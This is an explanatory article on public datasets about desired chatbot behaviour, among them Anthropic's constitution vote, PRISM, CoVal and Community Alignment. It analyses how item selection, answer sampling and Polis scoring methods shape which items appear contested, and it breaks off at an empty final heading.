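# Which topics divide people in public data on how AI should behave

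## What the data contain and what makes an item contested

Public data on how AI should behave record what ordinary people want from chatbots. Some of the data are votes on proposed rules, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The rest are scores and rankings people gave to chatbot answers. Companies and university researchers collect and release these judgements, often with each participant's age, country or religion. Most proposed rules win broad agreement, but some divide the participants.

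So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how their chatbots behave. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and that its developer then trains further to act as an assistant. In the most common form of this further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Developers also write down how they want the model to behave. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude on a list of principles that it calls a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about a public vote on such principles, cites "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values" as a motive. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) likewise starts from the view that no single institution should define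 ideal behaviour for everyone. The companies still make the final decisions, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its participants' answers suggested, deferred some and set others aside.

### Votes on rules and ratings of answers

An item is one thing that people vote on or rate: a rule, an answer, or a criterion for judging an answer. In a public consultation, people propose rules or vote on them, typically by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". A rating dataset holds scores or rankings of actual answers. The main collections are these:

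- Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the research paper on Anthropic's vote, report 38,252 votes by 1,002 American adults on rules for a chatbot.
- Global Dialogues has put questions about AI to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.
- Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered 1–100 scores for chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, over 8,011 conversations with 21 models.
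- Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and collected more than 67,000 further judgements.
- Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons between answers, made by people in five countries.
- OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers to each prompt they saw.
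- Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released another part of the OpenAI study, in which participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this").
- PARETO, the dataset behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), holds Americans' approval of chatbot answers on political issues.

PRISM can be used to check whether votes and ratings measure the same thing, because its participants both stated their principles and rated answers. If the two matched, a developer could ask people for their principles and skip the slow work of showing them answers. Before talking to any chatbot, participants scored how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factual answers averaged 88.7. The item on whether an AI should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54.2, and its scores varied far more.

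*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the scores that the same people later gave to 29,347 answers. Some features that the survey had not mentioned, including an answer's length, its formatting and the wording of refusals, were associated with the scores at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour the individual answers that scored higher on a computer's measure of that quality. Part of this gap may come from the crude measures, since a word count or a list of phrases cannot capture much of what a reader means by "factual". Still, two people who would vote the same way on every rule can score an answer differently because one of them likes short answers.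 A split in ratings is therefore weaker evidence of a clash of principles than a split in votes, and a vote is weak evidence of which answers the voter will like.

### Disagreeing about an issue, agreeing about the answer

A controversial topic is a subject on which people in a society disagree. A contested item is a single rule, answer or criterion on which substantial shares of participants take opposite sides. People can disagree bitterly about an issue, such as abortion, and still agree on how a chatbot should handle it.

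The first example is the statement "abortion is wrong". Kirk and colleagues place the question of whether abortion is wrong at the subjective end of a scale, with the capital of France at the other end. When they asked PRISM participants to raise something that people in their community would dispute, abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict were among the topics that came up significantly more often. So the statement counts as controversial by the participants' own judgment. However, it is about abortion itself, not about what a chatbot should do when a user asks about abortion.

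The second item is a rule that the chatbot should present both sides. Opponents and defenders of abortion can both vote for it, perhaps because each side expects to win the argument, or because each fears a chatbot that favors the other side. The public constitution that came out of Anthropic's vote contains a similar principle in favor of "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". To be included, a statement needed support in both of the opinion groups, which a computer had formed from people who voted alike. Huang and colleagues' cut-off implies estimated agreement of at least 72% in each group. But the voters were judging a general rule, and some of them might have made an exception for abortion if asked.

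CoVal comes closer to a test, because its participants rated criteria for one prompt at a time. One prompt asked about a disputed policy, whether universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, would help the American economy. Hitzig and colleagues found that participants, on average, gave positive ratings to presenting arguments on both sides and to staying neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. An average can hide dissenters, and each prompt had only about 17 raters. Even so, these two ratings fit the vote on the general rule.

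The third item is a person's rating of one particular answer about abortion. How much people disagree depends on what the answer says, and chatbots' answers differ a good deal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion and at first laid out both sides at length. OpenAI's GPT gave strongly liberal users highly pro-abortion answers, while its answers to strongly conservative users were split among liberal, neutral and conservative positions. People who rate answers from different chatbots may therefore be judging different items, even though the topic is the same.

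*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* measured whether opposing camps can like the same answer. Its large American study found that broad approval was possible even on highly contentious issues, and that moving from one-sided to balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10%. But average approval scores rarely exceeded 0.70 on either side, so many people were unhappy with answers meant to be fair to them.

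Some of that unhappiness may have little to do with politics. In PRISM, participants gave lower scores to answers that refused to engage and, to a lesser degree, to answers that stressed that an AI has no personal opinions. Someone can support the both-sides rule and still mark down an answer for sounding evasive. Kirk and colleagues also looked at clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one on whether God exists that came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Across such clusters, people still preferred different answers.

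On abortion, people disagree a lot about the moral statement and probably little about the general rule, while disagreement about a given answer can fall anywhere between. The evidence comes from different people in different studies, so it shows that disagreement can differ across the three, but not by how much.

People can also disagree about how a chatbot should respond when the topic itself is not controversial. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Nobody disputes that the chatbot should respond kindly, but one group of users may want it to draw on their faith while another wants a secular reply. That example is hypothetical, but the researchers also asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. They wrote some answers to lean toward traditional or secular values, and others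 toward security or self-expression. People within every country differed substantially in which answers they picked. A search limited to famous controversies would miss cases like these.

### Contested, rejected, unclear and noisy items

Low support for an item does not necessarily mean that people are divided over it. An item that most participants oppose is rejected, and people may agree about it as strongly as they do about a popular one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI and counted how many wanted or opposed each trait.

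| Trait of the AI | Wanted | Mixed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions, or bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Influencing users is the most opposed trait in the set, but it hardly divides people, since 265 of the 282 who mentioned it were against it. Human-likeness is contested, as a third of those who mentioned it opposed it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale score each trait by dividing the smaller camp by all mentions. Human-likeness scores 0.33 and influence 0.04, on a scale where an even split scores 0.5. The score can be misleading when few people mention a trait. For example, "spiritual life" scores 0.5 because one person wanted it and one did not. The counts also include only people who raised a trait unprompted (about 15% of participants for human-likeness), and two human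 coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the texts.

Anthropic's list of statements left out of its public constitution roughly separates those with low overall agreement from those that the two opinion groups did not both support. "AI should be an ordained minister" is in the first category. "The AI should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare" is in the second, as is a statement that put the common good first. Distinguishing a rejected rule from a contested one requires the full breakdown of votes, not just the level of agreement. If 35% of voters agree with a rule, the other 65% may all oppose it, or 35% may oppose it and 30% pass.

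OpenAI found that participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI system's ranking of the same answers under the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. They don't show that these topics divide people, because participants could agree with each other and still disagree with the Model Spec.

Other items look divisive because people do not understand them or interpret them differently. Organisers remove the worst before or after the vote. Huang and colleagues reduced 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by cutting or merging those that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, off the subject or too badly phrased. Hitzig and colleagues dropped criteria such as one that told the model both to be neutral and to take a side. Among the remaining statements, a high rate of passing is a warning sign. The Computational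 Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* describes a separate report section in Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic used, for statements that more than 30% of those who saw them passed on. A pass may mean confusion, indecision or a lack of interest, and the votes don't show which.

Different readings of the same word are harder to catch, because people still answer instead of passing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent, so asking them again would not reveal the difference. Similarly, nobody in the table above opposes truthfulness, but some of the 729 people who wanted it asked for expert consensus and others for unpopular views.

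Careless or arbitrary answers can also make an item look contested, because random votes pull it toward an even split. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and "signal" when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. If 90% of attentive voters support a rule and a fifth of all voters choose by coin toss, measured support falls only to 82%, which is still a clear consensus. Random votes are much more likely to distort the results for items that are already near an even split or have only a dozen or so raters.

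Real careless raters also don't err at random. Working with PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters erred in a systematic direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, yet most users of such data never check for inconsistent raters.

Careful raters can also be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over at least three sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. All had passed every attention check. Kidney allocation is very different from chatbot behavior, but the result suggests that even conscientious raters will answer hard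 items inconsistently, and that some of this inconsistency may come from people changing their minds.

Three questions arise about the items that are still contested after this sorting: what they are, whether the camps follow social divisions such as party, religion or nation, and whether the same items stay contested as people get used to AI. In Anthropic's vote, a computer found opinion groups, but these don't answer the second question. The computer sorted people by how they voted, and two people in the same group may have nothing else in common.

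## How the choice of questions decides what can turn out contested

A dataset can only show disagreement about items that its participants were asked to judge. Before anyone votes, the organisers decide who writes the items, which ones to discard and how many people will judge each one. They usually have practical reasons, such as keeping out spam, but every decision makes some disputes easier to see and hides others. This happens in four collections: Anthropic's vote on rules, PRISM, OpenAI's study with the CoVal dataset made from it, and Meta's Community Alignment.

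| Collection | Who wrote the items | People judging the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vote (2023) | Organisers wrote 21 statements, participants the rest | About 140 on average |
| PRISM (2023) | Participants wrote the prompts, 21 models the answers | 1 |
| OpenAI's study and CoVal (2025–2026) | OpenAI supplied synthetic prompts, answers and six criteria per prompt; participants could add criteria | About 17, but 1 for an added criterion |
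| Community Alignment (2025) | A model wrote the answers and the shared prompts; participants wrote further prompts | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

### Who writes the statements

Anthropic ran its vote with the Collective Intelligence Project, the organisation behind Global Dialogues. A survey company recruited participants to match American adults in age, gender, income and region. A screening step admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this screening, some people had submitted gibberish. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much less demanding criterion than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it, so the vote probably leaves out a good part of the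 public.

The organisers also started the vote with 21 seed statements, which they wrote themselves. In pilots without any, participants often did not understand what kind of rule to propose. Seven of the seeds drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. To get a varied set, the organisers tagged the statements by type, and they gave eight of them the tag "potentially controversial". According to these eight, the AI should:

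- never endorse conspiracy theories
- be respectful of non-Western perspectives
- prioritise the needs of marginalised communities
- rectify historical injustices and systemic biases
- protect free speech, even for potentially harmful content
- put the common good before individual preferences or rights
- put individual liberty and responsibility before collective welfare
- support democracy

None of the 21 seeds mentions abortion, religion, gender identity or immigration. Those subjects could enter the vote only if a participant proposed a rule about them, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could propose anything. The average participant cast only 34. The requirement cut down on repeats and nonsense, but it also meant that people had read about 30 short, general rules before they wrote their own.

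Huang and colleagues published two statements as examples of a split between the opinion groups. They are the two seed statements that weigh the common good against individual liberty. The organisers wrote both, although participants wrote most of the statements in the pool.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds materially affected the outcome, because the final pool had 275 statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That is convincing for the constitution, which consists of widely supported rules from a large pool, but less so for a list of disputes, because the two seeds make voters rank one good thing above another even if they value both. Many of the participants' own proposals asked for a single good thing, such as "AI should be respectful", which hardly anyone would vote against. Organisers can get more disagreement by writing statements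 that pose trade-offs.

Real people voted on the two seed statements, so the split on them isn't artificial. But it is unknown whether participants would have brought up the conflict between individual and community if nobody had suggested it. Two examples are also very few, and the groups differed on other statements in the full voting record.

The second filter came after people had submitted their proposals. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the vote on its own, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. It removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or badly phrased. It also removed statements that were technically infeasible or about product features rather than values. That left 275 of the 1,127 submissions.

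The moderators reworded statements and kept them where they could. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They also allowed political statements, such as one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, which received little support in the vote.

But some of the removals did exclude possible disputes. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot of 2023 had no way of reporting anything and a new constitution would not give it one. That reason is sensible if the aim is to train a model. But people seem likely to disagree about whether an AI should inform on its users, and the vote did not cover that question. The moderators also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. Huang and colleagues say that reasonable people could have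 decided such cases differently.

### Letting participants choose the topic

PRISM avoids seed statements altogether, because its participants wrote their own messages to the chatbots. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations, two of each of three types. The participant picked the type before typing the first message:

- In an unguided conversation, people could talk about anything.
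- In a values-guided conversation, they raised "something important to you or that represents your values". The instructions suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, they raised "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

Participants labelled the resulting 8,011 conversations themselves. This is valuable because people in different countries argue about different things, and a research team in Oxford would not think of them all. However, the label records only what the participant set out to do. Someone can choose "controversy" and then ask about something few people would dispute, or start an unguided chat that ends in controversy. Kirk and colleagues warn that the conversation types do not map perfectly onto how subjective a conversation is.

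The researchers asked for a third of the conversations to be about controversies, so the share of such conversations doesn't show how often people bring these matters to a chatbot in everyday life. Comparisons between conversation types, such as the one that marked abortion and gender identity as controversial, are safer. Timing may also have affected which topics came up, because Kirk and colleagues collected all the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and people asked to name something controversial are likely to think of what is in the news.

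A more serious limit for finding contested items is that each prompt in PRISM has one rater, because participants scored only the answers to their own messages. If one person asks for arguments for stricter immigration rules and another asks for arguments against them, each might get what they wanted and give it 90 out of 100. The scores would look like agreement, even though each person might have hated the answer the other received. The near-identical prompts about God's existence, on which believers and non-believers differed, partly get around this, but such prompts exist only where several people happened to ask almost the same question.

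PRISM is good evidence of what people consider controversial but much weaker evidence of which answers divide them, partly because the answers were so short. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the scores and participants would not tire. That left little room to present both sides of an argument, and participants who would have preferred a longer, balanced answer could not choose one.

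### Choosing prompts that people might dispute

OpenAI, by contrast, chose the subjects itself. Its roughly 1,000 participants ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had prepared to test parts of its Model Spec, which the participants did not read. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

The prompts were synthetic, from hypothetical users. Hitzig and colleagues list the twelve Model Spec principles behind them, all of which "could plausibly be considered subjective". Several are about opinion and evidence, such as presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, assuming an objective point of view, and expressing uncertainty. Others are about manner, such as being empathetic, not overstepping, and refusing neutrally and briefly. The rest include fairness, erotica and gore, and the targeted manipulation of political views.

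Asking about principles considered subjective is an efficient way to find disagreement, but OpenAI's staff decided which principles those were. If the public is divided over a principle that the company regards as settled, the study was unlikely to detect the division. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received.

OpenAI also built disagreement into the answers. A model came up with different views of the ideal answer, then wrote answers to fit them. Hitzig and colleagues say participants saw four of these, picked at random. OpenAI's earlier account instead describes three answers with differing opinions and one ordinary answer from GPT-4o, a model it offered at the time. Either way, participants saw a wider range of answers than a user would normally get. A participant who wanted the chatbot to take a side, for instance, was more likely to find an answer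 that did.

After the ranking, participants turned to the criteria for a good answer. Each prompt came with six ready-made criteria, which everyone who saw the prompt could rate. Participants could also add their own, but only the person who wrote a criterion ever rated it. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. At most 5,916 of these are ready-made, so at least 60% have a single rater and cannot be contested. Only the criteria that OpenAI supplied could show a split, although the participants' own might have been more divisive.

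Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria in two versions that differ in how much disagreement they show. CoVal-full keeps conflicting criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes one criterion that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary and another that it should give the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt that scored highly and do not conflict with each other, and for this prompt it includes neither of the two on religion. Someone looking for disagreement in CoVal-core would therefore find very little. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

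### Offering answers that differ

OpenAI's made-to-order answers solve an easily overlooked problem that affects most rating datasets. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, worked out the size of this problem and presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

In a typical rating dataset, a person sees a prompt with up to four answers and picks the best. The researchers get these answers by running a model several times independently on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differ. But the answers tend to reflect the same values even when their wording differs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" followed by a question about what was on the user's mind.

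Suppose two people rate these four answers. One thinks a chatbot should be good company, and the other thinks it should send the user back to work. None of the answers sends the user back to work, so the second person has to choose among four friendly invitations to chat. Both may pick the wording they like best, and the dataset will then show either agreement or what looks like a random difference in taste. The same happens with the grieving user from the earlier example. If all four replies are secular, nobody can choose one that draws on faith, and the data won't show any dispute about religion.

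Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models everyday prompts and checked whether sets of four answers contained at least one that leaned toward traditional values, such as religion and family ties. On average, only 15% of the sets did. The figure was 30% for what the researchers call survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

Showing people more answers would help only slowly. If each answer has the same chance *p* of being traditional, the chance of finding at least one among *n* independent answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 15% of four-answer sets include a traditional answer, *p* is about 4%. To raise that share to 60%, a researcher would need about 23 answers per prompt, far more than a person can sensibly compare. Mixing answers from several models doesn't solve the problem, because the models lean toward the same values. Increasing the randomness doesn't solve it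 either, because that changes the words more than the values.

The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The model has its earlier answers in context as it writes the next one, so it can avoid repeating them. The instruction mentioned neither tradition nor security, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%.

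GPT-4o now produced real alternatives for the procrastinating user. One answer welcomed the chat because life is about more than productivity. Another suggested five minutes of work first and pointed out that chatting might be another way to procrastinate. The two imaginary raters could now choose different answers, and their disagreement would show up in the data.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the old method loses information about what raters want. They replaced the human raters with a language model that had a fixed taste, such as a preference for traditional answers. This artificial rater chose among answers to PRISM's opening prompts, and the researchers trained a model on its choices. If the choices had recorded a preference for traditional answers, the trained model should have become more traditional. The same artificial rater then compared the trained model's answers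 with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means that training did not move the model toward the rater's taste.

Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models using a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It won 49% of the time when trained on independent answers from one model, 56% on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% on negatively correlated answers from a single model. Across all the values, training methods and model sizes, the new answers beat PRISM's originals in 31 of 32 comparisons. The artificial rater agreed with human labels only about 80–85% of the time, but it was the same rater throughout. Because its preferences were known and never changed, the result is strong evidence that a clear preference can almost vanish from a dataset when the answers are too similar. The evidence is weaker for other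 kinds of values, as Zhang and colleagues admit, because they tested only two dimensions.

This also changes how one should read PRISM. Agreement there on an answer's values may mean only that nobody saw an alternative.

However, offering more varied answers can make disagreement look more important than it is in practice, because people who would all have been content with the usual answer have to choose among four that reflect different values. In their separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues offered a model's default answer next to three chosen for their different values. People chose the default between 35% and 61% of the time, depending on the country. The main analysis excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or toward self-expression and would have skewed the results. People still differed when the defaults were included, but the main chart doesn't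 show how often they chose the default.

Community Alignment mixes the two kinds. In the first round of each conversation, people saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later rounds, all four answers were negatively correlated. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset, unlike PRISM, shows directly where people split over the same set of answers.

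Community Alignment's shared prompts leave out the best-known controversies. A model wrote them about subjects like travel, writing and planning, under instructions to avoid politics, hate speech, misinformation, human and civil rights, and physical and mental health, among other subjects. Participants' instructions encouraged them to raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but the researchers designed only the shared prompts to compare many people's choices. The dataset is therefore well suited to finding unexpected disputes, but badly suited to checking whether the expected ones appear.

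### What a count of contested items can show

When many people judge the same item and split over it, the split is evidence of a dispute among them, whoever wrote the item. After careless votes and misunderstandings are excluded, a count of such items can show the minimum number of disputes. It can also help to compare items within one collection, where everyone faced the same procedure.

The share of items that are contested is much harder to interpret, because the organisers largely control which items are counted. If 25 of the 275 statements in Anthropic's vote had split the voters, the share would have been 9%. Adding another 50 trade-offs, half of which also split the voters, would have raised it to 15% without anyone changing their mind. Repeating statements that people agree on lowers the share. Even after moderation, ten of the statements that Huang and colleagues later merged for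 the constitution asked for objectivity or a lack of bias, and another thirteen were about being reliable, factual or honest. All 23 count as separate points of agreement, although a stricter editor would have kept three or four.

Comparing the shares across collections is even less reliable, because OpenAI looked for subjective questions and wrote answers to suit different tastes, while Anthropic mostly let people propose rules that sounded good to them. A higher rate of disagreement in OpenAI's data would therefore not show that its participants were more divided, or that people had become more divided between 2023 and 2025.

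An item's absence from the list is poor evidence of whether people agree on it. It may be missing because moderators removed it, a model had instructions to avoid the subject, or only one person ever rated it. The collections also left some people out. Anthropic's voters had been following the news about AI, and the other three collections needed participants who knew at least some English. It is unknown whether people outside these groups would split over the same items.

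The four collections only partly fill each other's gaps. PRISM has prompts that people cared enough to write themselves, and the other three have many people judging the same thing. None of the four has a large group judging the same answers to a question that someone in the group wanted to ask.

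## How votes and ratings are scored for disagreement

To compare how much hundreds of items divide people, researchers usually turn the votes on each item into a single score and sort by it. Huang and colleagues used two such scores for Anthropic's vote, and these can rank the same two statements in opposite orders.

### How Polis forms opinion groups

One of the two scores depends on opinion groups, which the Polis software forms from the votes alone. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method.

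Polis starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Polis leaves out people with fewer than seven votes. Hardly anyone sees every statement, so many cells are empty, and Polis fills each one with the statement's average vote. In Anthropic's vote, only about 14% of the cells hold real votes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling cells this way attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

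Each row is now a list of 275 numbers, one per statement, which can be treated as a point in a space with 275 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the direction in this space along which people differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. Polis keeps only these two directions, which gives a flat map where people who voted alike are usually close together.

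Without a correction, people who cast few votes would land near the middle of the map, because their rows are mostly averages. Polis therefore multiplies each person's distance from the middle by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements, the factor is 2.8.

The map can leave out most of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber with 1,238 participants, the first direction captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. The first direction did separate Uber's supporters from its opponents. Grossi adds that principal components analysis was not meant for yes-or-no data.

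Finally, Polis divides the people on the map into groups with a method called k-means clustering. The method places *k* centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves the centres to make the total squared distance between people and their centres as small as possible. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with distance between them.

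Polis always divides voters into at least two groups, so finding two opinion groups is not evidence that the public has two camps. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations. Of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two, the minimum. Polis forms the groups from differences in people's votes, so the groups would appear to disagree on some statements even if everyone had voted at random.

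### Group-aware consensus and the polarization index

Group-aware consensus is meant to find statements that every opinion group supports, so that a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. It is the product, over all groups, of the estimated probability that a member agrees:

*consensus* = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ, where *P* = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one half when a group has cast few votes. With many votes, *P* is very close to the share of the group that agrees.

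Huang and colleagues also created a polarization index, which ignores the groups:

*index* = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. Here is how the two scores compare for two large groups of equal size in which nobody passes:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
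| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Two of these statements split the voters evenly overall. Group-aware consensus is lower for the one on which the groups oppose each other (0.09) than for the one on which each group is split internally (0.25). It is lowest for the statement that 90% of each group rejects, even though people largely agree on that one. A low consensus score therefore doesn't show that a statement is contested, and sorting from the lowest score up lists the most unpopular statements first.

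The polarization index avoids this problem because it treats broad support and broad rejection alike. But it gives both evenly split statements a 1, whether or not the groups oppose each other. Sorting by the index first and then comparing the groups' votes on the top statements is a better way to find contested items. Neither score uses party or nationality. Researchers can measure division along those lines with the between-group share, which is the part of the variation due to differences between the averages of parties or nationalities.

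Both scores are harder to interpret when many people pass. If 10% agree, 10% disagree and 80% pass, the index is 1, although most people took no side. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted index by multiplying the original by the share of votes that are not passes, which gives 0.2 in this example.

The adjustment only partly fixes the problem. If 60% agree, 40% pass and nobody disagrees, the adjusted index is still 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A statement with no "disagree" votes can score up to 0.25, so only a score above that guarantees that someone disagreed. Group-aware consensus has no such correction, so a pass lowers it as much as a "disagree" vote does.

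### The scores in Anthropic's vote

Across the 275 statements in Anthropic's vote, group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. If both groups agreed equally, a score of 0.70 would mean about 84% agreement in each. The median polarization index was 0.25, or 0.23 after the adjustment for passes. So for half of the statements, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were at least 75 percentage points apart.

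Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, which is a fair description of the typical statement. However, the median of 0.25 doesn't show how many statements were highly divisive. It could be the same with 5 such statements or with 100.

The agreement may also have less to do with AI than it seems. Gelauff's 119 consultations include some run by governments and political movements, and 81.7% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Participants voted "disagree" more often on statements that the organisers wrote before voting began (29% of votes) than on statements written by participants (17%).

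A statement needed a consensus score of about 0.723 to be included in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues arrived at this cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then adding public statements from the highest score down until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density because they did not know whether the training method would work otherwise, and because this made the two resulting models easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, the same votes would have produced a higher cut-off.

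The cut-off therefore excludes more than contested statements. It lies above the median, so at least half of the statements missed it. The excluded statements include popular ones that just missed, some that voters rejected, some that many people passed on, and some that divided the voters. For example, a statement with 84% support in both groups scores 0.71 and misses the cut-off, although few people would call it contested.

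### How few votes and extra groups change the list

Some items look contested only because few people have judged them. With two groups, a statement with no votes has a consensus score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as one that splits both groups evenly. If four people in each group vote and all agree, the score is 0.69, still below Anthropic's cut-off. With five in each group, it is 0.73. Small and colleagues say the method needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements.

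Anthropic's statements averaged about 140 votes each, which is enough for a rough measurement. If a population is evenly split, a random sample of 140 will usually show between 42% and 58% agreement. CoVal, with about 17 raters per prompt, is much less precise. If 80% of people support a criterion and 20% oppose it, there is about a one in ten chance that 6 or more of 17 raters will oppose it, which looks like a substantial minority. CoVal has up to 5,916 ready-made criteria. If all of them had 80% support, about 600 would still show at least 35% opposition by chance, compared with practically none if each had 140 votes.

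Someone who searches thousands of items for the most divisive ones will therefore pick out many that look divisive only by chance. A good safeguard is to identify the contested items using half of the raters and check them with the other half, although in CoVal each half would have only eight or nine raters.

In Polis, the number of votes a statement gets also depends on how people have voted on it so far, because the software shows some statements more often than others. Gelauff calculated the effect from the published formula. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everyone disagreed with, all else being equal, and after thirty votes it is 961 times as likely. A statement that split thirty voters evenly is shown about a quarter as often as one they all agreed with. Polis partly makes up for this by favoring statements that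 help distinguish participants, but unpopular statements can still end up with few votes and unreliable scores. An error in the code switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, well after Anthropic's vote.

The number of groups affects group-aware consensus even when opinions stay the same. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.59 with five. It would pass Anthropic's cutoff with two or three groups, but not with four or five. Splitting a group in two can never raise the share-based score, because at least one half agrees no more than the whole group did, and multiplying by the other half's share can't raise the result.

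This makes it misleading to compare scores from different consultations. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in Taiwan that had five opinion groups. The same level of support would score lower there than in Anthropic's vote, which had two. Taking the *k*-th root of the score, where *k* is the number of groups, would largely solve this, since a statement with 90% agreement in every group would then always score 0.9.

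The number of groups is uncertain. Polis updates its groups while people are still voting, and each update starts from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes came in. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations. It rose in 33 of those, which would lower many consensus scores. Gelauff does not consider the new numbers more correct than the old ones, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. The polarization index avoids this problem because it doesn't use groups.

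### Spread and agreement in ratings

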